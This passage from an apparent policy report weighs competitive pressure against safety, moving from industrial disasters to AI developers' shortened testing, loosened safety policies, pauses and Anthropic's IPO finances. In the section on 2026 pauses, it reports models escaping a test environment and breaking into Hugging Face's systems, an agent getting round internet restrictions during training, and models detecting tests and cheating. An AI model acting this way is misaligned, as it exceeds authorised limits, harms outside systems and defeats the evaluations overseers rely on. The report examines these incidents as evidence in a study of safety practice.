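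NASA had called off a launch the day before, on 27 January, because of crosswinds. This supports Vaughan, because it suggests that managers were willing to lose a day for safety when they recognised a danger. They did not recognise the danger of the cold, and the engineers who objected had no figures to show how much worse the seals would perform. The engineers were also challenging a risk that their own company had repeatedly accepted.

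Vaughan still thought that years of tight budgets and schedules had shaped what people at NASA considered normal. This economic pressure probably mattered more before the final evening than during it. Waiting for warmer weather might have delayed the launch by a few days, whereas stopping flights to redesign the joint would have taken many months. A more relaxed schedule might have led NASA to fix the joint if it had been in place since 1981, but it might not have changed the decision on 27 January.

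Better communication could also have prevented the launch, even under the same pressure. The most senior officials did not know about the engineers' objections, and the commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known all the facts. Nobody had invited NASA's safety staff to the telephone conference.

### Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, the Macondo oil well blew out in the Gulf of Mexico, and the explosion on the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon killed 11 people. According to MIT Sloan (2024), the well then leaked between 53,000 and 62,000 barrels of oil a day until mid-July. BP operated the well, Transocean owned the rig, and Halliburton supplied the cement meant to seal the well.

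The pressure at BP's Macondo well came from the cost of delay rather than financial strain, since BP was a rich company. The well was about six weeks late, and each further day cost BP roughly $1m.

A presidential commission examined nine decisions that had increased the risk. Mother Jones' *Oil Spill Commission Report* (2011) notes that seven of them saved time. BP did not wait for more centralisers, which centre a pipe in the hole so that cement can fill the space around it evenly. The companies pumped the cement without waiting for the results of stability tests, and BP skipped a survey of the finished seal. BP also used leftover materials in the fluid that separated the drilling mud from seawater, and did without extra barriers in the well. Rig workers did not investigate further when a pressure test gave puzzling results, and they did other jobs while replacing the heavy mud with seawater.

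The commission's chapter on the blowout says that many decisions saved significant time and money "whether purposeful or not", according to ABC13's *Commission releases key findings of BP oil spill investigation*, but the commission did not claim that the companies had chosen danger to save money. A congressional committee had gone further during its own investigation. *Time after time it appears that BP made decisions that increased the risk of a blowout*, published by the campaign group Oil Change International, quotes a letter in which the committee wrote that BP appeared to have repeatedly chosen risky procedures to cut costs and save time. But the committee was putting questions to BP, and its letter was not a final finding.

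The centralisers show why motive is hard to establish. A BP manager complained in an email that installing the extra ones would take ten hours, but he also feared that they were the wrong kind and might come loose in the well. The email proves that he considered the time, but not that he would have accepted the centralisers if they had been quick to install. The commission also couldn't establish that more centralisers would have prevented the blowout.

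The workers who accepted the pressure test seem even less likely to have knowingly taken a gamble, since they were standing on top of the well. Federal rules didn't explain how to do the test or what counted as passing. No one had told the crew about similar near-misses on other rigs, according to Safety+Health's *Blame to go around*.

BP's losses also suggest that it misjudged the danger. The disaster eventually cost it more than $60bn. At $1m a day, another day of checks would have been worth the money if it lowered the chance of such a loss by more than 1 in 60,000. A company that understood the risk would have waited even if it cared only about profit. *Commission won't be last word on Gulf oil spill* (2011) reports the commission's view that nobody was considering the risk when the decisions were made. Pressure may help explain this, because each shortcut had a visible benefit and seemed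 harmless on its own. If delay had cost nothing, the companies would probably have waited for at least some of the missing tests, but nobody knows whether those tests would have prevented the disaster.

### Airlines after deregulation

The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 ended the American government's control of airlines' fares and routes. New airlines entered the market, fares fell, and several famous carriers eventually went bankrupt. The rate of fatal accidents was lower in the decade after the act than in the decade before, although many people had expected the surviving airlines to save money on maintenance and training. From February 2009 to April 2018, no passenger died in an accident on an American airliner.

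The act left safety regulation in place. The FAA still licensed pilots, approved aircraft and inspected maintenance, so airlines could compete on price but could not cut the precautions the agency required.

The falling rate does not prove that competition was harmless. Better engines, navigation and warning systems had been making flying safer for decades, and it might have become even safer without the new pressure. Arnold Barnett and Mary Higgins found in 1989 that airlines founded after deregulation had a worse safety record than established ones, but Adib Kanafani and Theodore Keeler found no such difference in the same year. Other research found more accidents at some less profitable carriers, which suggests that a good national average can hide airlines with worse records.

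The 1996 ValuJet crash, which killed 110 people, is an example of what people had feared from airline deregulation. ValuJet was a young, fast-growing, low-fare airline that hired other companies to do much of its maintenance. A contractor's workers put dangerous oxygen generators on board as cargo without the required safety caps, and investigators blamed the contractor, the airline and the FAA. However, deregulation did not produce a general rise in the accident rate.

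### Covid-19 vaccines

Vaccine development usually takes years, partly because companies take one expensive step at a time. A firm that builds a factory before its trials finish may end up with millions of useless doses. In May 2020 the American government launched Operation Warp Speed, which paid several companies to prepare for production while they were still testing, so taxpayers would bear most of the loss if a vaccine failed.

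Moderna, a small company that had never sold a product, received about $1bn to develop its Covid-19 vaccine and a further $1.5bn for the first 100 million doses. It tested the vaccine on about 30,000 people, while Pfizer and BioNTech tested theirs on about 44,000. American regulators authorised both in December 2020, less than a year after scientists published the virus's genome. The companies saved time by overlapping steps normally taken in sequence and by building on earlier research. The virus was also spreading so fast that the trials quickly recorded enough infections to compare the vaccinated and placebo groups.

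Pfizer still took a financial risk despite government support. It refused American funding for development and paid for its own preparations. The government agreed to buy 100 million doses for $1.95bn, but only if regulators authorised the vaccine, so Pfizer stood to lose its investment if the vaccine failed.

These contracts reduced what companies would lose by testing for one more month. Governments ordered from several companies, so coming second was not a disaster, and a firm with a public grant didn't need early sales to survive. American law worked in the opposite direction by protecting manufacturers from almost all lawsuits over the vaccines, which reduced what they could lose by selling a harmful one. Regulators made up for this by forcing companies to wait. They refused to authorise a vaccine until at least half the participants in its trial had been followed for two months after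 their last dose.

Even these trials could not find every danger. About 22,000 people received the vaccine in Pfizer's trial, so it would probably miss a side effect that strikes one person in 100,000. Doctors later discovered rare side effects of several Covid-19 vaccines, including blood clots and inflammation of the heart.

Russia approved its Sputnik V vaccine in August 2020 after trials on only 76 people, before its large trial had begun. This was hasty by most standards. The vaccine performed well in the large trial, so there was no disaster for investigators to study.

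### What disasters leave out

Almost every large project has a deadline, a budget and a rival. Investigators who study only projects that end in disaster will find pressure in most of them, whether or not it did any harm. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 hypothetical projects are under heavy pressure, and that every project has a 1% chance of an accident, with or without pressure. We would expect 10 accidents, 8 of them in projects under pressure, even though pressure had no effect on the risk.

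| Chance of an accident under pressure | Accidents under pressure | Accidents without pressure | Share of accidents that involved pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 4 | 2 | 67% |
| 1% | 8 | 2 | 80% |
| 2% | 16 | 2 | 89% |

In the first row, pressure halves the danger, perhaps because it makes people concentrate. Yet someone who read all six accident reports would still find pressure in four of them. Because of this selection problem, measuring the effect of pressure also requires knowing how many projects under pressure ended well, and commissions don't investigate those.

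The same problem affects the evidence inside each inquiry. Seven time-saving decisions at one well are weak evidence unless we know how many such decisions crews make at wells that never blow out. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* notes that Challenger was the shuttle programme's 25th flight. NASA had hurried many of the earlier flights too. Hindsight makes the problem worse, because an email about saving ten hours becomes important evidence after an explosion but would otherwise have been forgotten.

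Adding the airlines and the vaccines does not solve the problem, because they are well known for having gone well. We cannot estimate from two successes and three disasters how often pressure leads to either.

Case histories can show how pressure passes through an organisation, which a table of accident rates would miss. None of the three inquiries found an order to accept a known danger, so a researcher who looked only for executives telling staff to cut corners would have missed the pressure. At Boeing, a promise to a customer became a design objective, and then a reason to describe new software as old. At NASA, commitments to fly on time helped lead to a meeting where engineers had to prove that a launch was unsafe. At Macondo, the daily cost of the rig gave several companies a reason to save a few hours each, and nobody was responsible for the total risk.

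To estimate how often economic pressure does harm, researchers need records that people keep whether or not a disaster follows, such as injury logs, inspection results and near-miss reports. The earlier near-misses on other rigs, for example, could have helped researchers measure the danger and might have helped the crew of the Deepwater Horizon recognise it.

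## What AI developers have done under competition

AI developers publish few records comparable to a factory's injury log. Outsiders learn about their decisions mainly from company announcements and from employees who talk to journalists anonymously. A company has reason to present its testing favorably, and the employees who complain may be the unhappiest. An anonymous account becomes much more credible when the company confirms part of it.

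### Tests that got shorter

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024. Two months later, the Washington Post, citing three unnamed people, reported that some members of OpenAI's safety team had felt pressure to rush new tests for catastrophic risks so that the company could meet its launch date. One of the three said that OpenAI had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe.

A representative of the OpenAI team that ran the tests, whom the newspaper also did not name, confirmed that the testing had taken only a week. He thought this was enough time but admitted that the timing had been "squeezed". A spokesperson, Lindsey Held, denied that OpenAI had cut corners and said that it would allow more time in future. In April, the team had agreed with executives that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version that it had already tested. The tests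 could therefore still change which version OpenAI released, but probably not the release date.

It is less clear why OpenAI's leaders chose that date. Nobody quoted in the article named a rival as the reason. OpenAI presented the model the day before Google's annual developer conference, which suggests competitive pressure, but it might have wanted to upstage Google even if it had no fear of falling behind.

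In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had made a much larger cut in the time it allowed for safety tests. According to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025), the company had gone from allowing months to allowing days. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) attributes the report to eight people familiar with the matter. Swan's critical commentary, *The Trials and Tribulations of an AI Arms Race*, gives the extremes as six months for GPT-4 and less than a week for some testers of a newer model, o3. One o3 tester blamed the hurry on growing demand.

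One named organisation, METR, supports part of this. The non-profit, which measures what AI models can do on their own, said it had only three weeks with o3 and o4-mini and tested an earlier version than the one OpenAI released. It warned that more thorough tests would probably reveal more. Three weeks is longer than "days", but different testers may have had different amounts of time.

Johannes Heidecke, who then led OpenAI's safety systems, replied that the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. The Decoder reports that OpenAI cited efficiency gains from automated tests. OpenAI also said the versions it gave testers were almost identical to the final ones.

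Automation and more frequent releases could each explain part of the change. OpenAI can now improve a model without a major new training run, so each release may differ less from the last. A developer that tests one new model a year for 24 weeks spends as much time on testing as one that tests six for four weeks each. But if a dangerous ability takes eight weeks to find, only the first developer will find it before release.

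Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, questioned whether OpenAI was keeping its commitment to train special versions of its best models for dangerous tasks, to test what someone with bad intentions might get out of them. The Decoder notes that OpenAI's safety report on o3-mini gave such a result only for the older GPT-4o.

Safety work also seemed to lag behind releases at developers other than OpenAI. Swan notes that Google published its safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after releasing the model, and that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had still not published one for Grok 3. A late report may mean that testing was late, or only that the developer was slow to write up completed tests.

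By July 2026 the complaints had spread beyond OpenAI. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, some unnamed testers said they got far less time before a release than they used to, in some cases days instead of weeks. Larger tests also need more computing power, and several testers often had to share one connection to a model, with a cap on its use. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, said a harder cybersecurity test would require him to buy unpublished software flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each.

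In the testing rule, these shortages lower Δp, the reduction in accident risk from another month of tests. Some models now also detect when they are being tested and cheat, which lowers Δp further. A developer that cares only about its own losses would then have less reason to wait, even if its rivals were no closer than before.

Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, gave Axios a different explanation for the short tests. He said companies don't have to let outsiders test their unreleased models, so testers have to stay on good terms with them and can't insist on more time. A monopolist could treat its testers the same way, so it is difficult to say how much of the lost time is due to competitive pressure.

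### What happens to a safety policy when a rival moves

Companies' published policies are evidence of how competition affects safety. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced a new version of the policy the company uses to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. Under the new version, OpenAI may lower its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

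The full policy, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), sets conditions on this. OpenAI must confirm the rival's release, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Swan omits these conditions when describing the clause as permission to release a model with a "critical" risk once a rival has done so.

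One reasonable argument for the clause is that if criminals can already get a dangerous ability from one company's model, a second company that withholds it prevents little harm and loses customers. But the clause also lets the least careful developer affect everyone else's standards. Suppose safeguards could be scored from 0 to 10 and OpenAI's score is 8. If a rival releases a similar system with a score of 3, OpenAI could drop to just above 3, provided it met the other conditions. Any other company with the same clause could do the same.

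OpenAI's top executives make the final decision on whether the company has met the conditions. A group of internal safety leaders makes recommendations, but the executives can act without it, and the board can reverse their decisions. OpenAI did not invoke the clause in its public account of the safeguards for GPT-6 Astra, the most capable model it had released by September 2026.

Companies can also disagree with outsiders about what their policies require. Fortune (2026) describes one dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI released in February 2026 and treated as a high cybersecurity risk. Safety experts said that OpenAI had skipped safeguards against a model acting on its own, which its policy required. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only if the model could also work independently for long periods. The policy mentions this condition where it describes the risk, but not where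 it lists the required safeguards, so each side can cite part of the text. No outside body had the authority to settle the question before the release.

Anthropic made the clearest concession to competition when it dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The pledge had been part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, but the version that took effect on 24 February 2026 omitted it. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

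Anthropic's new policy resembles the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which a leader can take more safety precautions when its lead is larger. A company that considers itself more careful than its rivals could defend the change, since stopping alone might only put a less careful company in front. But in a close race nobody has a significant lead, so the policy would constrain Anthropic least when the temptation to cut corners is greatest. Rivals also have less reason to slow down in response if Anthropic will drop its promise when they catch up.

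Anthropic's own policy shows that competition led the company to weaken a safety commitment, though this doesn't prove that it released anything too early.

### OpenAI's "code red"

In late November 2025 Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which some users preferred to ChatGPT. On 1 December OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" in a memo telling staff to concentrate on improving ChatGPT. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) relied on unnamed people for its account of the memo. According to Goldman (2025), Google had done much the same three years earlier, when ChatGPT appeared.

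OpenAI released its next model, GPT-5.2, on 11 December. Briefly's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 'code red' response to Google is coming next week* carries a journalist's report, again from unnamed sources, that OpenAI had planned the release for later in December but moved it forward because of competitors. OpenAI did not respond before publication. Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, told reporters at the launch that the model was not a direct result of the code red (Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*).

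Both accounts could be true. OpenAI couldn't have developed GPT-5.2 in ten days, so work on it must have begun before the memo, but the company could still have changed the release date. The case is unusual because it includes a claim about when OpenAI would have released the model without the added pressure. If the claim is right, competition brought the release forward by at most 20 days.

That doesn't make the deployment hasty, because the same report described the model as ready and nobody has identified a test that OpenAI dropped. The code red also delayed other projects, including advertising and AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. Agents can do more damage than a chatbot, so the pressure may have slowed OpenAI's riskier work while speeding up a safer product. Windows Central's *Gemini 3 launch had less of an impact on ChatGPT* reports that Altman later thought Gemini 3 had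 hurt ChatGPT less than he had feared. OpenAI therefore seems to have changed its plans for a few weeks to avoid a loss it was overestimating.

### Models and training that developers held back

Developers have also delayed models when rivals were close. In summer 2025, OpenAI postponed for the second time the release of an open-weight model, which anybody can download. Altman said the company needed more time for safety checks, according to PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo*. A developer can't withdraw such a model after release, so it has more reason to find faults beforehand.

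On 7 April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its unreleased model Claude Mythos could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. The company gave access only to selected organisations. According to Gizmodo, it also began moving many employees, including about 150 product engineers, to security, reliability and privacy work around that time. Restricting access may have cost Anthropic less than it seems, because the company could still work with important customers and needed fewer chips to serve them.

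In July, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then found that its own models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. Both companies paused some of their work. Some of the pauses affected reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives OpenAI's account, and OODA Loop summarises Anthropic's.

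| Company | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Research runs in which its best models could execute code or use internet tools | Some resumed fairly quickly, while others were still on hold on 18 August |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | Outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models | No end date by 31 August |
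| Anthropic | Its own tests of unreleased models | Briefly |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models | Several weeks, with some still on hold on 31 August |

OpenAI wrote that its new security measures had caused "great cost and delays", but gave no dollar figure. It estimated that monitoring its models takes about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. Before the breach, it had monitored only the work it considered most dangerous, perhaps partly because of the computing power required. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later said the company had moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work around August, according to TheWrap. At Anthropic, product teams stopped developing new features, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

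These measures had less effect on the next release than on later ones. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the highest danger level in its policy. At that level, a model can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without human guidance. OpenAI released Astra 27 days later, on 3 September, but limited access to its most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group. OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release, but did not say when it had originally meant to release the model. The Rundown AI quotes Altman as saying in August that the pause would affect "further out releases".

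On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". The news agency ANI reported that he proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators without waiting for other companies. Altman agreed that developers needed to slow down and promised to match Anthropic's commitment. According to ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry didn't need a general slowdown, and he mentioned that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns.

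OpenAI stopped more of its work after 20 September, when one of its agents got around restrictions on internet access during training and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that the company stopped that training run and paused all other work in which its most capable models used tools. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites.

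A few days later, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters' summary, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. This is the best evidence of restraint in the record, because OpenAI gave up a release it had already scheduled. By contrast, OpenAI reportedly moved the release of GPT-5.2 forward.

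### Why they slowed down

The most obvious explanation, that OpenAI and Anthropic had to repair their security, can explain only some of what they did. A company can hardly keep using a test environment that has just let a model out, and OpenAI restarted its largest run once the new security requirements were in place, as one would expect if the pause was for repairs. But the need for repairs doesn't explain why Anthropic restricted Mythos, or why OpenAI shelved a finished or nearly finished model.

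OpenAI's policy may also have had some influence. Since April 2025, it had said that OpenAI would halt development of a model at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards. When Astra approached that level, OpenAI stopped part of the work and continued the rest under stricter controls, which critics could call less than a halt. Still, without this written rule, the executives would have found it easier to keep to the original schedule.

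Fear of legal and reputational harm would raise D, the loss a developer would bear in an accident. On 16 November California's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging that it had failed to contain experimental systems adequately, which OpenAI disputes. The lawsuit came too late to cause the pauses, although a company that has broken into someone else's computers will expect to be sued. An investigation of several AI companies by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, could have influenced developers earlier. An FTC official confirmed the investigation to Reuters on 30 September, and Axios reported that it had begun before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. However, fear of legal consequences can't easily explain the open-weight delay of 2025 or the restrictions on Mythos in April 2026, because both came before the summer's incidents.

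Developers that rushed also risked losing employees. Several of OpenAI's senior safety staff had recently left, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left without a pause (*OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). The breach is a likelier trigger for the pauses than the AI employees' petition for an international slowdown, because OpenAI says that it stopped its first research runs immediately after the breach. Some people in the industry credited the petition, Fortune (2026) reports, and it may have made the longer pauses easier to announce.

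Commercial interest alone might explain how GPT-6.1 Astra's developer handled the model. Businesses don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions on their own computers, so the developer's interest in a fault like this is largely the same as everyone else's. The fault also showed up in tests. The same developer might behave differently if a model mainly endangered people who would never learn which company had harmed them.

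It is harder to tell whether the companies slowed down because they expected each other to do so. In mid-August Anthropic still said its safeguards made it unnecessary to pause its most capable models, so OpenAI announced its own pause without any public promise that its closest rival would follow. Two weeks later Anthropic disclosed that it had stopped some training for several weeks after its own incidents. It had probably been holding back part of its work while arguing that no general pause was needed, so its public statements were a poor guide to its actual pace.

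That secrecy is a serious obstacle in Fudenberg and Koh's model, because firms can keep to a slower pace only if each soon notices when the other speeds up. Altman said in November that he didn't know whether Anthropic's approach was safe, and that Anthropic didn't really know what OpenAI was doing either. The same week, OpenAI announced that it was bringing in researchers from METR and Apollo Research, another testing organisation, which is close to the remedy Fudenberg and Koh suggest.

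Developers' behavior so far doesn't show whether Fudenberg and Koh's model or Tan's is more accurate. In Tan's model, developers with close rivals don't slow down after an accident unless a rule binds them all. OpenAI dropped a planned release without such a rule, after learning that its AI model was less safe than it had hoped. That could still fit Tan's formula, in which a lower chance that the system is safe can delay deployment. A better test would be a case where a developer held back a model with good test results because of an accident elsewhere.

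### Whether rivals used the gap

Other developers kept releasing models during the pauses. The Hindustan Times reported that Meta launched an open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, on 10 August, and 9to5Mac reported that xAI released Grok 4.6 two days later. Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash on 2 September, according to iClarified. 9to5Google and Business Today reported that Google announced its new leading model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September. Google restricted access to that model at first.

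None of these releases shows that a rival sped up to take advantage of OpenAI or Anthropic. Muse Glimmer and Grok 4.6 appeared within four weeks of OpenAI's disclosure of the breach, so their developers had probably done most of the work before then. If a pause in training gave rivals an advantage, it would appear months later, when the paused company's next models came out late. Google's restricted release and Meta's delay of a Muse model are signs of caution, though either company might also have had commercial or technical reasons.

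The two companies that paused also kept competing, since a developer can slow its training and still hurry to sell models it has already trained. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, the day after it published its account of the pauses, and Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's essay. When OpenAI released Astra, it said that the model surpassed Anthropic's best, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026).

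Slowing down may cost a developer business even if no rival speeds up. Hornstein, in *Anthropic, OpenAI 'Pacing' Spooks Some Startup Customers*, reports that the two companies' pledges to pace AI development worried some of the startups that buy their models. A firm that builds its product on someone else's AI may prefer a supplier that promises steady improvement. Anthropic nevertheless announced a further delay to its training at the end of November.

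### What developers could record

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued in August that pacing means developers give themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, rather than delay for a fixed period. By that definition, a two-week pause could be too short for one model and unnecessary for another. To judge a pause, outsiders would have to know which tests the developer considered necessary and whether it completed them.

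Developers rarely publish how long they test a model, and they almost never publish the release date they would have chosen without rivals. A simple log for each model could fill much of this gap. The developer would record the planned release date, every change to it and the reason given at the time, which is more reliable than a reason given after an accident or a successful launch. The developer would also record when each test began and ended, which version was tested, how much computing power and staff time the testers had, and whether any result changed the release decision.

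Researchers could then compare models that were nearly ready when a rival made a surprise release with those nearly ready at quieter times. Surprise releases are useful for this comparison because, like the hurricanes in the study by Aretz and colleagues, their timing is outside the control of the developer being studied. For example, models might usually get 40 days of testing but only 30 after a rival's surprise release. If the developer had planned 40 days for both groups and the tests had gone equally well, competitive pressure would be the most likely reason for the difference. If release dates came earlier but testing time didn't change, the developer probably cut something else, such as time spent on marketing or new features.

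Companies would not want rivals to read such a log, but they could give it to the outside evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let in. The evaluators could publish averages after a delay. They would need entries from several developers over several years.

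## Investors, cash needs and stock listings of AI developers

Developers usually keep their reasons for moving a release date private, but outsiders can examine a developer's need for money once it sells shares to the public. American law then requires it to publish accounts and lets investors sue over false statements. Anthropic published its prospectus, which describes the company to potential investors, on 26 October 2026. OpenAI has not published one, so the best figures for late 2026 are Anthropic's.

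### Growing revenue and fixed bills

An AI developer has to book much of its computing power years before it knows how much its customers will use, as The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks from AI* explains. Even a developer with fast-growing sales therefore risks paying for capacity that its customers don't use.

Anthropic's sales have grown very fast:

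| Period | Revenue | Operating profit or loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $4.6bn | −$8bn |
| January to March 2026 | $4.7bn | −$1.7bn |
| April to June 2026 | $11.6bn | +$1.0bn |
| July to September 2026 | $17.0bn | −$0.6bn |

The 2025 figures come from a draft prospectus that Reuters and other outlets saw, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). The later figures come from the public prospectus and an amended version that Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* summarises, with the first quarter worked out by subtraction. The net loss reported in headlines for the first half of 2026 was much larger, at $80.7bn, but $72.4bn of it was a non-cash accounting charge on financing that investors can convert into shares. The charge grew because Anthropic became more valuable.

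By 30 September, Anthropic had committed to spending about $895bn, almost all of it on computing power and infrastructure. Spread evenly over ten years, that would be nearly $90bn a year, while third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $68bn a year. The draft prospectus gave a lower figure of $518bn, and a New York Times tally came to as much as $807bn, including deals whose cost depends on how much capacity the suppliers deliver. 24 Chasa's *Anthropic подаде документи за излизане на борсата*, a Bulgarian summary of Reuters' reporting, says that Anthropic either can't cancel about 80% of the $518bn or must pay it even if it doesn't use the capacity.

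Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* quotes Anthropic as expecting to pay SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, about $3.1bn a month once SpaceXAI has delivered all the capacity in their contract, probably in December 2026. That alone would equal 55% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue.

The revenue is less certain than the costs. Most of it depends on how much customers use the models, and many large customers have no long-term contract. Two customers provided nearly a quarter of it in 2025. Fixed costs also magnify the effect of a revenue shortfall on profit. A company with revenue of $100bn and fixed costs of $90bn makes $10bn, but it would lose $5bn if its revenue were 15% lower.

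Anthropic told investors that its success depends largely on continuing to develop the most advanced models. These accounts do not break down its earnings by model, but its growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, which may give some indication. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi links the slowdown to customers' dislike of several Claude models and to the strength of GPT-6 Astra. But OpenAI released Astra only on 3 September, so it can explain little of a slowdown over the whole quarter. Thezvi also mentions claims that customers use AI less in summer.

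### Is cash short?

Anthropic had $131.7bn in cash and short-term investments on 30 June, out of $141.1bn it had raised since its founding. Its operations brought in more cash than they used in the first half of the year. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* contrasts this with OpenAI, whose losses deepened.

The price of Anthropic's debt can be used to roughly estimate λ, the value of a dollar now in the testing rule. According to thezvi, the company's junior debt, which is repaid after its other debts, traded at a yield of about 8.5% a year. A company that can borrow at that rate should value a dollar today about as much as $1.09 a year from now. In the invented example, λ had to reach 1.5 before the firm released early, so the cost of borrowing would hardly affect Anthropic's decision.

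But most of this money is recent. Anthropic had $20.3bn in cash and investments at the end of 2025, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*. Its holdings therefore grew by $111bn in six months. By thezvi's figures, only $3.9bn of that came from the business itself, so almost all the rest must have come from investors and lenders. If they had been less willing to invest or lend in those six months, Anthropic would have had far less money to meet the same contracts.

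The pressure on Anthropic in late 2026 therefore came mainly from the expectation that its revenue would keep growing. It had enough cash for the coming year but had signed contracts that made sense only with that growth. In the rule, this pressure raises V, the prize for being first, more than λ. A company that loses customers to a rival loses revenue it was counting on to pay for computers it has already ordered. Lenders and investors would notice the problem before the money ran out, and λ would then rise as well.

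OpenAI may be under more financial strain, but the public figures are older and less reliable. Altman wrote in November 2025 that the company had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. The Information, citing unnamed people, reported in September 2025 that OpenAI expected to use up about $115bn in cash by the end of 2029. OpenAI has grown a lot since then, so neither figure shows how short of cash it was when it paused training in 2026.

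### One company lists and the other waits

OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock-market listing in June 2026. The Los Angeles Times reports that Altman later signalled that the company would not go ahead amid mounting safety risks. Anthropic listed on 19 November, in a sale that raised about $81bn. Some of this may have gone to existing shareholders, because Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) offered their shares as well as new ones.

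Altman's reason is plausible. A listed company reports its results every quarter, and a developer about to miss analysts' forecasts might shorten its tests so that a new model could bring in sales before the quarter ends. Other companies seem to have met forecasts by compromising workers' safety. If OpenAI stayed private, it would avoid this quarterly deadline but would still have to satisfy its investors.

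Safety concerns would have led OpenAI to delay its listing, but so would the bad market. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*, a news report, describes a global fall in AI and technology shares, higher borrowing costs, and companies postponing their listings because markets were unsettled. A company with growing losses would have been unlikely to get a good price. Reuters reported that after Anthropic disclosed some of its finances to investors, its expected value fell from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion in a week.

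If a coming share sale pushes developers to hurry, Anthropic should have moved faster than OpenAI in the autumn of 2026. It did release Claude Opus 5.5 about a week before the draft prospectus leaked, and the new model would have helped to impress investors. But GPT-6 Astra had come out less than three weeks earlier, so Anthropic also had a competitive reason for the release. Both companies then showed some restraint when OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic postponed a training run. The companies also didn't choose their listing plans at random, so comparing the two can't separate the effect of a listing from their other differences.

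### What Anthropic told investors about safety

Anthropic gave 93 of the 335 pages in its prospectus to risks, while SpaceX gave 38 of more than 250, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Companies have a legal reason to list every danger they can think of, since an investor who loses money can't easily complain about a risk the company disclosed. A long list is therefore weak evidence of how likely Anthropic thinks any of the dangers are. The company's admissions about the cost of safety are more informative, because they might put buyers off.

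Investors knew from Anthropic's disclosures that caution could cost them money. The company acknowledged that its models could develop too fast for it to put adequate safety measures in place. It regularly has to judge whether a model is safe enough to release, and it admitted that it could get this wrong, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. If a dangerous ability comes to light only after release, it may have to withdraw or retrain the model "at significant expense", according to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*. It also disclosed that it had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns.

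Anthropic has, in effect, warned investors that it might move too fast or too slowly. By thezvi's reading, the company's core plan is to have its models do more and more of the work of building their successors, and it claims that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this. David Hsu, who studies technology companies at the Wharton School, told CBS News in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race while acknowledging that "capability could outpace safety."

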